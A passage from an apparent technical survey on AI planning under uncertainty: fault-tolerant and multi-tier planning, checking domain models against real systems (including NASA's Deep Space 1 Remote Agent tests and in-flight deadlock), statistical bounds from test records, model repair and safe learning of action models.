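Domshlak (2013), in a later paper also called *Fault Tolerant Planning*, gives an example with five locations. A robot has to drive from location 1 to location 5. The roads from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 3 are safe. On any other road the robot may get a flat tyre, and it may then end up at either end of the road. Locations 2 and 3 each have one spare tyre.

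With k = 0, the robot drives through 3 and 4 to 5 and ignores the spares. With k = 1, it needs this plan:

| Situation | Action | Without a fault | With a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 1 | drive to 3 | at 3 | not possible |
| at 3, spare not yet picked up | pick up the spare | spare on board | not possible |
| at 3, spare on board | drive to 4 | at 4 | flat tyre at 3 or 4 |
| at 4, spare on board | drive to 5 | goal | flat tyre at 4, or at 5 (goal) |
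| at 3 or 4, flat tyre | change the tyre | good tyre, no spare left | not possible |
| at 3 or 4, spare used | drive on | at 4, then at 5 (goal) | ignored, because f is already 1 |

Every fault in the first four rows leads to the goal or to a state that the last two rows cover. With k = 2, the robot first fetches the spare from location 2, returns to 1, and then collects the other spare on its way through 3. No plan tolerates three faults, because every route to location 5 uses a risky road, and after three flat tyres at the start of that road the robot has no spare left. For the same reason, the problem has no strong or strong-cyclic plan.

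Tolerating even one fault can make a plan much more reliable if faults are rare and independent. In a run of 20 actions that each fail with probability 0.01, the probability of at least one fault is about 18%, but the probability of two or more is about 1.7%.

Domshlak shows that limiting the number of faults also makes planning easier. Deciding whether an ordinary FOND problem has a solution is EXPTIME-complete. If each action has only one primary effect, deciding whether a k-fault-tolerant plan exists is in PSPACE, the same class as classical planning. If k is also fixed and executions have polynomial length, the problem is in NP.

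When each action has only one primary effect, a plan has only one execution without faults, which keeps the number of executions with one or two faults small. If the fault-free execution has L steps and each action has at most b outcomes, there are at most about bL executions with one fault and (bL)² with two. For 30 steps and two outcomes, these limits are 60 and 3,600. This advantage disappears if actions can have two primary effects, because there can then be many executions without faults.

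Domshlak also translates these problems into classical planning problems, using extra copies of the state variables to keep track of the unfinished branches. He tested the translation on 30 random grids with safe and unsafe roads and ten spare tyres. A planner for uncertain outcomes showed that 29 of the grids had no strong plan. For k = 1, 2 and 4, the same planner found a fault-tolerant plan, or proved that none existed, in only 16 of 90 cases within ten minutes. A classical planner given the translated problems settled 85 of the 90.

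Jensen and colleagues point out that making an ordinary plan first and then planning a recovery from each possible fault only checks whether that particular plan can tolerate a fault. If it can't, the planner has to try another, perhaps many times. Their algorithm for k = 1 instead works backwards from the goal and builds a main plan and a recovery plan together. It adds an action to the main plan only if the recovery plan already covers every fault the action can have. When no action qualifies, it extends the recovery plan.

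Jensen and colleagues tested this algorithm on models of real systems. It was roughly twice as fast as the general method on models of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft and a power network. In a model of a Belgian steel plant, where a fault can permanently disable a machine, only a version that also used an estimate of the distance to the start performed well. Jensen and colleagues had to leave two of the four original errors out of the spacecraft model because the spacecraft's electrical system lacked the redundancy to handle them.

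In *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption*, Camacho and McIlraith (2016) object that the designer has to choose k in advance, even when some plan could tolerate any number of faults. They define "normative" plans, which reach the goal after any finite number of listed faults, provided the system then behaves normally. The five-location problem has no such plan, since the robot can run out of tyres. But one does exist for a robot that sometimes drops a block on the table, since it can pick the block up again however often this happens.

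An agent can also make a new plan after each fault. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* (2013) combines planning for a limited number of faults with continual replanning and reports that the results can be near-optimal. If a new k-fault-tolerant plan exists from the current state, the agent can tolerate k further faults. In the five-location problem, a robot that has just used its only spare at location 4 may have no such plan.

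### A ranked set of models

A fault-tolerant plan keeps the same goal whatever faults occur. Ciolek and colleagues instead let the designer supply several models, each with its own goal. In their example, a robot in a corridor starts at its base, cell c2, and must reach c0. It can walk through c1 or run directly to c0.

| Model | Outcomes of walking one cell | Outcomes of running | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
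| D3 | arrives | arrives | at c0, neither scratched nor broken |
| D2 | arrives, perhaps scratched | arrives, perhaps scratched | at c0, not broken |
| D1 | as in D2, or is scratched without moving | as in D2, or breaks | at c2, not broken |

The robot begins with D3, the most idealised model, and its policy for the D3 goal. After each action, it checks whether the current model allows the outcome. If not, it switches to the most idealised model that does, and uses that model's goal and policy. Suppose it walks to c1 and arrives scratched. D2 allows this but D3 does not, so the robot gives up on arriving undamaged and continues to c0. If it then tries to walk from c1 and is scratched without moving, only D1 allows the outcome. The robot then heads back to base, retrying if it fails to move, since the policy for D1 may assume fairness.

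These switches work only if each model's policy can start from every state in which the robot might adopt that model. Ciolek and colleagues call these the model's triggering states and include this requirement in their definition of a solution. As a result, the less idealised models restrict what the robot may do even while it is still using D3.

This is why the robot must walk. In D3, running reaches c0 in one action, but in D1 running can break the robot, and "broken at c2" would then be a triggering state for D1. No policy for D1 works from that state, because a broken robot cannot act and every goal requires it to be unbroken. The planner must therefore reject running at the start, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Walking takes longer but always keeps a goal reachable in these three models.

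The method depends on detecting that a model has failed, and some initial states prevent this. If the robot is already scratched when it starts, a new scratch changes nothing that the model can represent. Every successful step is therefore consistent with D3, so the robot keeps D3 and its goal of arriving unscratched. It can never reach that goal, so the problem has no solution. The designer can make the problem solvable again by dropping the condition about scratches from the D3 goal.

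Planning separately for each model would not ensure that the policies connect at the switches, so Ciolek and colleagues combine the models into a single planning problem. Each action gets two versions:

- The normal version has the outcomes of the current model, plus a special outcome that passes control to the second version.
- The second version has the outcomes of every model, and it records the most idealised model that explains the result.

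After the second version, a bookkeeping action either keeps the current model or switches to a lower one. The planner may assume fairness for the normal version but not for the second. It must therefore prepare for the worse outcomes without relying on them, so it cannot deliberately repeat an action until a failure gives it an easier goal. Ciolek and colleagues prove that every strong-cyclic solution of the combined problem gives a valid set of policies, and that every valid set corresponds to such a solution.

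Ciolek and colleagues' experiment shows that current planners can solve these problems, but not that they can do so quickly. They knew of only one available planner that could handle fair and unfair actions together, and it took about 600 seconds to produce a 29-state controller for the three-cell corridor. A preliminary change made the planner about 30% faster by using the fact that the robot never returns to a higher model.

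One limitation is that the robot can't return to a higher goal. After a temporary fault, it keeps the lower goal even if someone has repaired the cause. The models also need not fall in a single order from most to least idealised. If two different models explain an unexpected outcome, the robot may have to choose between them arbitrarily, and it can't reconsider the choice.

### Replanning with a model that has failed

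In practice, an agent often has only one model and replans whenever something unexpected happens. Ciolek and colleagues ask why an agent should keep reasoning with a model that events have just shown to be wrong.

When an action has an unexpected outcome, the model may be wrong about that one action and right about everything else. The outcome may also have been an accident that will not recur, in which case changing the model would only make later plans more cautious. Domshlak describes classical planning with replanning as a popular and effective way to control autonomous systems. But if the cause persists, as with the read-only file, replanning with the same model can produce the same failed plan again.

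The agent could correct its model, as Wong and colleagues' robots do when they revise their assumptions. This is hard if the agent has seen only one failure or if the true behavior is too complex to model, as when a robot handles soft objects. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (2020) presents CMAX, a method that leaves the model's predictions unchanged. When an action's result differs from the prediction, the agent marks that combination of state and action as incorrect. It then plans with a penalty on every marked combination, so it looks for another route to the goal.

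An agent with two backup tools could work this way. If the first tool stops without making a copy, the agent marks it as incorrect in that state and tries the second. The agent does not need to know why the first tool failed or what that tool will do next time.

CMAX is guaranteed to reach the goal if there is always a path from the current state that avoids every combination known to be incorrect. The backup agent in the original example has only one tool, so it has no other way to make a copy once it marks that tool as incorrect. CMAX also performs badly if the model is slightly wrong about every action, because the agent finds errors wherever it goes. In large or continuous state spaces, the agent also treats states within some distance of a known error as unreliable, and the designer has to tune that distance for each task. In simulation, CMAX did better than methods that updated the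 model while the robot was running.

A follow-up, *CMAX++* (2020), lets the robot use a transition that the model predicts wrongly if the robot's experience shows that the transition helps. It replaces the requirement for a path without known errors with a requirement that the model be optimistic, meaning that it never overestimates the true cost of reaching the goal. Under this condition, the robot reaches the goal within |S|³ steps each time it repeats the task, where |S| is the number of states. The bound is 512 steps for eight states but about 10¹⁸ for 20 yes-or-no variables, so for larger problems it guarantees eventual success but not a useful deadline.

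These guarantees also require that the robot can still reach the goal after it finds an error in its model. Suppose the corridor robot used CMAX with D3 as its only model. D3 is optimistic and predicts that running is the shortest route, so the robot would run. If it broke, it would have found an error in D3 but could no longer move, so CMAX's guarantee would not apply.

### Surprises that none of these plans cover

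The guarantees that remain after a surprise all come with conditions on the surprise itself.

| Method | What the agent can still guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Universal plan | the original goal, from the new state | the model can express the state, and the goal is still reachable |
| k-fault-tolerant plan | the original goal | the model lists the fault, and at most k occur |
| Multi-tier planning | the goal of the model it switches to | one of the models allows the outcome |
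| CMAX | the original goal, eventually | a path without known errors always remains |

A robot that has prepared for one flat tyre can still fail if it gets a second. The designer may have chosen k = 1 because two independent faults were very unlikely, but a road covered in nails can cause both. A fault missing from the model can make the robot fail the first time it occurs, whatever the value of k. For example, a spare tyre doesn't help if the road to location 4 is closed.

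The corridor robot has a similar problem if walking can break it, because none of its models includes that outcome. If the robot breaks, the controller has no model to switch to. A catch-all model below D1 would cover every unexpected outcome, but it could guarantee only a goal that a broken robot already satisfies.

None of these methods can restore the file if the first unexpected outcome is an interrupted backup that destroys it. Fault-tolerant and multi-tier planning could prevent the loss by rejecting the tool before the agent uses it, just as the corridor robot avoids running. This works only if the designer has listed the file's destruction as a fault or included it in one of the models.

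## Checking a hand-written domain model against the system

The plans in the previous section cover only the faults that the designer included in the model. So before the backup agent runs on anyone's disk, its designer needs to check whether the outcome lists match what the tool and the disk actually do. Engineers have many ways to check a planning model, which they use to answer three different questions.

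| Question | What the check compares | Example for the backup agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plan correct in the model? | a plan with the domain model | Is *copy* true whenever the plan deletes the original? |
| Does the model have the required formal properties? | the domain model with a written requirement | Can any sequence of actions make the harm condition true? |
| Does the model describe the system? | the domain model with the real disk and tool | Can a power cut during a backup destroy the original? |

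Only the check against the real system tests the model's coverage of outcomes. The backup agent passes the other two checks even though its model omits the power cut.

### Checking plans with VAL

*VAL*, from King's College London, checks plans written in PDDL, the usual language for planning models. Given a domain model, a problem and one or more plans, it tests whether every action's precondition is true when the action starts. If a precondition is false, VAL reports which facts would have to change. For example, it would reject a plan that deleted the original before making a backup, and report that the fact *copy* has to be true.

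VAL can also account for gradual processes and exogenous events if the domain model includes them. In one of its examples, the water level in a bath rises while the tap runs, and an event floods the floor when the water reaches the top. If the goal includes a dry floor, VAL rejects a plan that leaves the tap running too long. But it would accept the same plan if the designer forgot to include the flood event, even though the real bath would still overflow.

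### Checking the model against requirements

*Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2017) defines a domain model as a formal specification of part of an application's requirements. Those requirements may be written in logic, drawn in diagrams or held only in experts' minds. A typical requirement is that no truck is in two places at once.

A model checker can test such a requirement by searching every state that the model can reach from a given starting point for a violation. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of actions that leads there, called a counterexample. McCluskey and colleagues note that this exhaustive search is not feasible for larger models, because the number of states can be astronomical.

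*Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) shows that a model checker can also return irrelevant counterexamples, which are sequences that no sound planner would produce. In the paper's example, a diver has to photograph a location in an underwater cave and return to the surface. Every swim and every photograph uses one oxygen tank. The safety requirement is that the diver is never away from the entrance without a full tank within reach.

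Checking this requirement alone finds a violation in which the diver prepares one tank, enters the water and swims to the first location, with no air left for the way back. But the diver neither takes a photograph nor returns, so a planner with those goals would never choose this sequence. Shrinah and Eder warn that a designer who tries to eliminate such counterexamples may restrict the model unnecessarily and block actions that good plans need.

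A similar case appeared in an earlier study of a model for scheduling a mission's science activities. The goal was to schedule five activities that produce data, and the buffer had room for four blocks. In the counterexample, both of the activities that empty the buffer ran while it was still empty, so there was no room for the fifth block. A planner would have discarded that schedule because it misses the goal.

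Their remedy is to look only for sequences that violate the requirement and also reach the goal. If p is the safety condition and g is the goal, the model checker tests the formula

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g).

This formula is false exactly when p is false at some point and g is true at some point. Shrinah and Eder also block all further actions once g is true, because a planner stops there. Without this change, the checker returned a counterexample in which a diver completed the mission, went back into the water and drowned. With the change, neither the model checker Spin nor the planner MIPS-XXL found a counterexample, so in this model a plan for that goal never leaves the diver without air. Shrinah and Eder prove that the method is correct for planners whose plans contain no superfluous steps.

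The result applies to one goal and one initial state. If the goal includes only the photograph, the check returns a plan in which the diver takes it but cannot get back to the surface. Shrinah and Eder dismiss this counterexample because the goal doesn't include getting back. But a planner given this goal could produce the same plan, so the designer also has to control which goals people can set.

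The method also assumes that each action has one outcome. Suppose the designer of the backup agent adds the interrupted backup to the outcome list and uses a planner that accepts weak plans. In one execution of the plan, the power cut destroys the file. This execution violates the harm condition but never reaches the goal, so a goal-constrained check would discard it. When actions can have several outcomes, the designer has to check all the executions of a plan, including those that never reach the goal.

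### Reference models and quality criteria

If the designer already trusts another model of the same system, a tool such as D-VAL can compare the two. D-VAL tests whether two domain models are functionally equivalent, meaning that planners can use them to solve the same set of problems. This is useful for checking a model that someone has rewritten to make planning faster, or for comparing a machine-generated model with a hand-written one. But two models can be equivalent and still omit the same outcome, especially if their designers worked from the same manual.

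In *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati use an older scale with four levels of model maturity. An "initial" model still has syntax errors. A "compilable" model can be read by a planner but does not capture the domain's full behavior. A "runnable" model can solve at least some of the intended problems. A "proven" model meets the requirements of its application and is ready for production. It should be accurate, consistent, complete, adequate and operational.

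We can call an outcome list accurate if every outcome on it can really happen, and complete if it includes everything that can happen. Coverage requires only completeness, because extra outcomes do not invalidate a strong plan. However, a designer who checks completeness against the written requirements may approve a model that omits power cuts because the requirements never mention them. On this scale, "proven" does not mean that anyone has proved how the real system behaves.

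Most designers may not be using the tools that exist. McCluskey and colleagues report that most teams in a 2016 competition to engineer planning models relied on a text editor and their own expertise, and that some did not know specialised tools were available.

### Testing the Remote Agent's planner

In May 1999, a program called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Its planner turned goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation, into a schedule of activities. Another component, the Executive, carried out the schedule by running many tasks at once and sending commands to the spacecraft. A third, Livingstone, inferred the condition of the hardware from those commands and from sensor readings.

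*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team tested the planner in advance, because nobody would have a chance to inspect a plan before it was executed. The planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by finding no plan within its time limit. It had billions of possible inputs, and the team could run only 289 test cases.

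The testers described each input by 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera switch and the time the spacecraft needed to turn. For parameters with many possible values, a test engineer picked a few, mostly by intuition. One set of 126 cases contained every pair of the chosen values at least once. Such a set stays small because its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Another set of 119 cases changed one value at a time from an input that was known to work, which made it easier to find the cause of a failure.

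Smith and colleagues also needed a way to recognise an incorrect plan. They saw little point in validating the model against itself, so they wrote a separate set of requirements. Spacecraft experts reviewed the requirements in English, and a program checked each plan against a version translated into logic. The program also checked whether the plans obeyed the constraints in the domain model, which is the kind of check VAL performs.

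The two sets of cases revealed 129 bugs. Changing one value at a time found 104 of them, and the pairs added 25. Other tests and chance discoveries during development revealed 64 more. The two sets found 88% of the known bugs that led to incorrect or missing plans, but only half of those in the interfaces and the planning engine. One bug depended on three quantities: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation pictures and the length of a turn. Tests of pairs could not reliably find it, and the team found it by luck.

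These percentages include only bugs that somebody eventually found. Smith and colleagues knew of no way to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a planning model, and they write that they had no objective measure of the planner's final reliability. A faster computer would not have helped much, because running the cases took only 0.1 of the 5.6 work-weeks in a test cycle. The rest went into updating the tests after changes, interpreting results and handling bug reports.

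### How far the tests involved the spacecraft

Most of the tests compared the software with a simulator. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team ran hundreds of cases on its cheapest test systems, which used simulators the team had written. The most realistic systems contained spare flight hardware, but other groups needed them too, and the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them.

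Nayak and colleagues argue that results from the less realistic systems carried over to the realistic ones because the flight software had the same range of possible responses on all of them. This is itself a coverage assumption, because a simulator will not produce an outcome its developers do not know about, however many tests they run.

Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that the planner's tests assumed a spacecraft turn took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. The longer turns stressed the planner in a way that the formal tests had not covered. The team discovered this before the flight.

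The mission also changed in March 1999, two months before the experiment, when new restrictions from the spacecraft's managers led the team to replace a six-day scenario with a two-day one. The activities now followed each other without slack, and the planner ran out of time more often. The team worked out 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and tested 88 of the 172,800 possible start times, all at or around those moments. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would still fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times. Such a failure was not dangerous in itself, because the spacecraft stayed idle until it had a plan and could remain idle indefinitely.

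By then, fixing a bug had become risky because every change could introduce new errors and there was little time to repeat the tests. A review board rejected 18 of the last 66 proposed changes. The team often restricted the scenario so that a known bug would not occur, instead of changing the software. In the terms used earlier, they added an environment assumption and made sure it held.

### A deadlock in flight

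Some of the Remote Agent's software had also been formally checked. In 1997, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used Spin to examine part of the Executive, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They took 12 work-weeks to condense about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, and checking the model took about a week.

They found five errors. In their summary, they describe all five as concurrency errors, which occur when tasks running at the same time interleave in an unexpected way. According to the detailed account, four were of this kind and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The developers thought ordinary testing would probably have missed the errors.

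One error was in a background task that checks whether the spacecraft is still in the condition that other tasks need. After each check, the task reads a counter to see whether anything has changed in the meantime. If not, it sleeps until the next change. But if a change occurs after the task reads the counter and before it goes to sleep, the task misses it. The backup agent has the same weakness when the cleanup job runs between the agent's last look at the copy and the deletion. Havelund and colleagues recommended making the counter check and the start of the wait a single step that no other task can interrupt.

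The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, the engineers noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned. Two tasks in the Executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. The cause was an error of the same form as the one in the background task, but in a part of the Executive that programmers had written after the 1997 check. The error had not shown up in more than 300 hours of ground tests.

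Havelund's group then tried to find the error without help from the people who had diagnosed it, knowing only that it involved communication between the planner and the Executive. Some members picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code on a Friday, and by Sunday the others had reproduced the deadlock with a model checker. This is good evidence that the method could have found the error before the flight if someone had applied it to that code, although the group was also helped by having seen the same pattern two years earlier.

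The spacecraft was unharmed. The engineers ended the run and prepared a new six-hour scenario, which met the remaining objectives that Friday. They left the deadlock uncorrected because they had not had time to test a fix properly. During the second run, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost, so the Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state became wrong, but this also did no harm.

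Neither fault lay in the planner's domain model. The plan correctly included switching off the engine, but the Executive never sent the command. Of the conditions in the transfer result for strong plans, the deadlock violated executability and the lost message violated correct reading. Perfect outcome lists would not have prevented either fault. Bernard and colleagues write that their formal tests had concentrated on the domain models and exercised the rest of the software only as a side effect. They conclude that "Model validation alone does not suffice".

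### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the designer of the backup agent runs the tool 300 times, under the same conditions as in later use, and never sees an unlisted outcome. If such outcomes occur independently at a rate r per run, the probability of a clean record is (1 − r)^300. For a rate of 1%, this is about 4.9%. A clean record would therefore be surprising if the rate were above 1%, and statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. For n clean runs, the exact bound is

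1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n.

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but these tests cannot rule out a rate of 1%. At that rate, someone who uses the tool 20 times has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of meeting at least one unlisted outcome. To bring this figure down to 1%, the designer would need about 6,000 runs with no unlisted outcome.

The numbers for the Remote Agent are nearly the same. If we treat the deadlock as an event with a constant rate, 300 hours without one give an upper bound of about 1% per hour. At that rate, the probability of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of the flight would be about 18%. The ground tests would therefore not have ruled out this failure even if conditions in flight had been identical.

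The bound applies only to the action that the designer has tested. If 290 of the 300 runs are backups and 10 are deletions, the bound for deletions is 26%. The bound also covers only outcomes that the test can detect, so 300 partial copies could be recorded as successes.

The formula also doesn't apply to hand-picked cases. It would give a bound of about 1% for the 289 test cases for the Remote Agent's planner, but the team chose those cases to provoke failures, not as a random sample of what the planner would face in flight. Choosing cases this way is often a better way to find bugs, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the failure rate.

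### Estimating what the tests have not yet shown

Tests often do produce surprises. Suppose that 300 backups turn out as follows:

| Outcome | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| a good copy | 270 |
| a reported failure, with the original intact | 27 |
| a good copy and a false alarm | 1 |
| no change and no report | 1 |
| the original destroyed and no copy | 1 |

The designer adds the last three outcomes to the list and wants to know how likely the next run is to produce another unlisted outcome. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of outcomes seen exactly once divided by the number of runs, which here is 3/300, or 1%. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

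To see why this works, take one of the 300 runs at random and ask whether its outcome also occurs among the other 299. The answer is no only for the three outcomes that occurred once, so the probability is 3/300. The run we took out is in the same position as a new run after 299 earlier ones. More exactly, if outcome i has probability pᵢ and N is the number of runs, the expected value of the estimate is

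Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1).

Each term is the probability that run N produces outcome i and none of the N − 1 earlier runs did, so the sum is the probability that run N produces an outcome not seen before.

The estimate is rough when it is based on only a handful of outcomes. In another 300 runs, the designer might easily see one such outcome or six. If every outcome in the record occurs at least twice, the estimate is zero, although the 95% bound for a clean record of that length is still about 1%. The estimate also gives only the combined probability of the unseen outcomes, so the designer cannot use it to identify them, and one of them may be the loss of the file.

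### When the conditions change

Both calculations assume that future runs will have the same outcome rates as past ones, but an update to the backup tool or a fuller disk can suddenly change those rates. Even without such a change, the runs may not be independent. If the designer runs all 300 tests on one disk, the results provide a lot of information about that disk and very little about disks in general. The robot gripper in Nguyen and colleagues' example poses the same problem.

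When Deep Space 1's planner made its first plan in flight, its search took a different course from the one in a rehearsal the day before. The spacecraft and the ground system had different versions of a file that listed asteroids, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still found a correct plan, but the rehearsal had not tested the problem it solved in flight.

Both calculations also fail if someone acts against the system, because test results don't limit how often an adversary can cause an unlisted outcome. Suppose the backup tool destroys any file with a certain unusual name. Such a file may never come up in 300 ordinary runs, but an attacker who knows about the fault can use that name every time, which raises the failure rate from nearly zero to 100%.

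The planner can distort the rates in a similar way even without an adversary. A planner tends to favor actions whose bad outcomes are missing from the model, as in the corridor example, where the robot's plan was to run. Tests of randomly chosen actions may therefore underestimate how often the plan leads to bad outcomes. Testing the plan's actions in the states where it uses them gives more relevant results.

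### Repairing the model

When a test reveals an unlisted outcome, someone has to change the model. Bercher and colleagues define model repair as refining an existing model until it satisfies a given set of constraints. They distinguish it from model acquisition, which starts with little or nothing. A constraint can be a sequence of actions that must work in the repaired model, or one that must not work because it failed in reality. It can also be a general property, such as a truck never being in two places at once, but Bercher and colleagues know of no method yet for repairing a model to satisfy this kind of property.

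Many repairs usually satisfy the constraints, and Bercher and colleagues consider the choice between them an important and neglected question. In the backup model, the smallest repair after an interrupted backup is to add one outcome to "backup" in s0. A more cautious designer would ask what else an interruption could do and might add a half-written copy or an interrupted deletion, although the test result supports only the smallest repair.

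One of the most common constraints in this research is that a planning problem must have a solution. This makes sense if a designer has left out an effect or added a precondition by mistake, but it is dangerous if the model is correct and the problem has no solution. Once the designer adds the outcome in which the backup destroys the file, no strong plan exists. A program free to change anything could restore one by removing that outcome. If the goal were only to free the disk space, the program could also drop the precondition that a copy must exist before the agent deletes the original. The planner would then return a plan with a valid proof. To prevent this, the designer can require the repaired model to allow every observed outcome and forbid changes to preconditions that protect the file.

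A repaired model also needs new tests, because it necessarily agrees with the runs that the designer used to repair it. If the designer adds the three surprising outcomes from the table, the model fits all 300 runs, but the 1% bound would apply only after 300 further runs without a surprise.

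## Domain models learned from data or written by language models

Model repair starts from a model a person wrote. Other programs build the whole model from records of what actions did, or use a language model to write it from a description. Such a model does not depend on what one designer remembered to list, but its guarantees still hold only if it includes every outcome the actions can have.

### Learning from successful runs

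*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers agents for which even one failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body. Such an agent can't try actions to find out what they do, so it has to learn from records of plans that succeeded earlier, perhaps under a human operator's control. Each record gives the value of every variable before and after each action.

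A fact here can be negative, such as "not *fail*". For each action, the program learns two things:

- The preconditions are all the facts that were true every time before the action.
- The effects are all the facts that became true during the action at least once.

The learned preconditions of an action a are the facts that held before every recorded step of a, ⋂ s, and its learned effects are the facts that became true in at least one of those steps, ⋃ (s′ \ s), where s and s′ are the states before and after a step.

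Suppose the records contain three runs of "delete original":

| Before | After | Preconditions learned so far | Effects learned so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *orig*, *copy*, not *fail* | not *orig*, *copy*, not *fail* | *orig*, *copy*, not *fail* | not *orig* |
| *orig*, *copy*, *fail* | not *orig*, *copy*, *fail* | *orig*, *copy* | not *orig* |
| not *orig*, *copy*, not *fail* | no change | *copy* | not *orig* |

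After the first run, the learned model forbids deletion when the tool has reported a failure. The second run removes that restriction. In the third, someone repeats the deletion after the original is gone, which shows that *orig* isn't a precondition either. The learned entry is then the same as the one in the hand-written model.

The proof that the learned model is safe deals first with preconditions and then with effects. An action's real preconditions were true before every recorded run of it, so the learned model includes them all, and the agent can carry out any action that the model allows. The model can miss a real effect only if that fact was already true before every run. The fact is then a learned precondition, so the missing effect would change nothing. Every plan that a planner finds with the learned model therefore works, however few records there are, provided that each action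 always has the same effects.

With few records, the planner may find no plan for a solvable problem. Stern and Juba limit how often this happens, assuming that new problems come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Let |X| be the number of variables, d the largest number of values that any of them can take, and |A| the number of actions. If the number of records m satisfies

m ≥ (2 ln d) × (|A| / ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ)),

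then with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner solves a new solvable problem with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, three yes-or-no variables and two actions require 259 records, and 50 variables and 20 actions require about 16,500. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extends the method to actions with parameters, so that a record of deleting one file also helps the program learn about deleting others.

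The learned preconditions describe when an action works, not when it is wise. Suppose one record shows somebody deleting a worthless file without a backup. The deletion succeeds, so the program removes *copy* from the preconditions of "delete original". The model is still correct, but now only the harm condition prevents the planner from deleting a file that has no copy.

### All the models that fit the records

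Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, track every model consistent with the records. After the first run in the table, the preconditions of "delete original" could be any subset of *orig*, *copy* and "not *fail*", which gives eight possibilities. Its effects must include "not *orig*" and could also include either or both of *copy* and "not *fail*", since both were true afterwards. That gives four possibilities for the effects, so the action has 32 possible models.

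Storing all these models separately would be impractical, so the program stores only the most and least restrictive ones and updates them after each record. From these, Aineto and Scala construct two models with opposite properties:

- The sound model allows a transition only if all the consistent models allow it. In the example, the agent can delete the original only in the state where *orig* and *copy* are true and *fail* is false.
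- The complete model allows a transition if at least one consistent model does. The agent can delete the original in any of the eight states. In s0, where there is no copy, the deletion may leave nothing or may create a copy, because a single record cannot rule out that deletions create copies.

They prove that no other sound model allows more transitions and no other complete model allows fewer. The sound model has the same preconditions and effects as Stern and Juba's. The complete model must be non-deterministic, because the consistent models may predict different results for the same action.

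The sound model satisfies the coverage and executability premises of the transfer result, so its plans work. The complete model satisfies coverage but may allow an action that the agent can't carry out, so a plan made with it may fail to reach the goal. A proof that the plan avoids harm still holds if a failed attempt changes nothing. If no plan exists in the complete model, none exists in reality.

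The alternative outcomes in the complete model reflect missing information rather than chance. A real action always has the same result in the same state, so fairness does not hold, and a strong-cyclic plan may loop forever if it depends on an outcome that can't occur.

Unlike Stern and Juba's program, this one also learns from failed attempts. Suppose a disk rejects a command to delete the original in s0. Of the three possible preconditions left after the first run, only *copy* is false in s0, so *copy* must be a real precondition. With this failure and all three runs in the table, the sound and complete models allow the same transitions.

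Aineto and Scala tested how well both models classified unseen attempts as possible or impossible in four standard planning domains. The complete model generally did better with few records, but the sound model often overtook it with more.

### What the proofs assume

Both papers assume that the program has the right variables, that the records are accurate, and that each real action has fixed effects and a simple list of preconditions. The backup tool violates the last assumption because it sometimes makes a copy and sometimes reports a failure. If the records contain both results from s0, no deterministic model fits them, so the set of consistent models is empty. Aineto and Scala point out that an empty set means either that the records are inaccurate or that the modelling language cannot describe the real system.

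But if every recorded backup succeeded, the set is not empty. The program learns that "backup" always makes a copy, and the planner returns a plan with a valid proof. Records of successful plans are especially likely to cause this error, because whoever selected them left out the failures.

How much soundness guarantees depends on whether actions are deterministic. A model is sound if everything it predicts can happen, so for an action with only one possible result, a sound prediction must be that result. But if the action has several possible results, a model that lists only the good copy is still sound, even though it violates coverage by omitting the others.

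Missing variables also go unnoticed. If the records don't include *complete*, the learning program can't distinguish a partial copy from a full one, just as a designer can't from the test logs.

### Learning actions with several outcomes

Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, extend safe learning to actions with random effects. One run that ends with a fact false shows that a deterministic action does not make the fact true, but a random action may have that effect and not have produced it on that run. Juba and Stern conclude that strict safety is impossible for random actions, and they instead learn a range for each effect's probability.

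If an effect has never occurred in n runs where it could have, its range is

[0, ln(1/δ) / n],

where δ is the chance of error that the designer accepts for that range. For 300 backups that never destroyed the original and δ = 0.05, the upper limit is 1%, the same as the bound for a clean test record. For all the ranges in a model with three variables and two actions to be right together with 95% confidence, the limit rises to about 1.8%. More records lower the limit but never bring it to zero. A planner can use these ranges to calculate a minimum probability of success, but the records cannot justify a strong plan's claim that an unseen outcome is impossible.

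Juba and Stern also prove that a planner with enough records can do almost as well as the policies that produced them. For a model the size of the backup model and runs of two steps, their formula requires about 185 billion records to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a loss of at most 0.1 in the probability of success. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the proof shows only that this number is sufficient.

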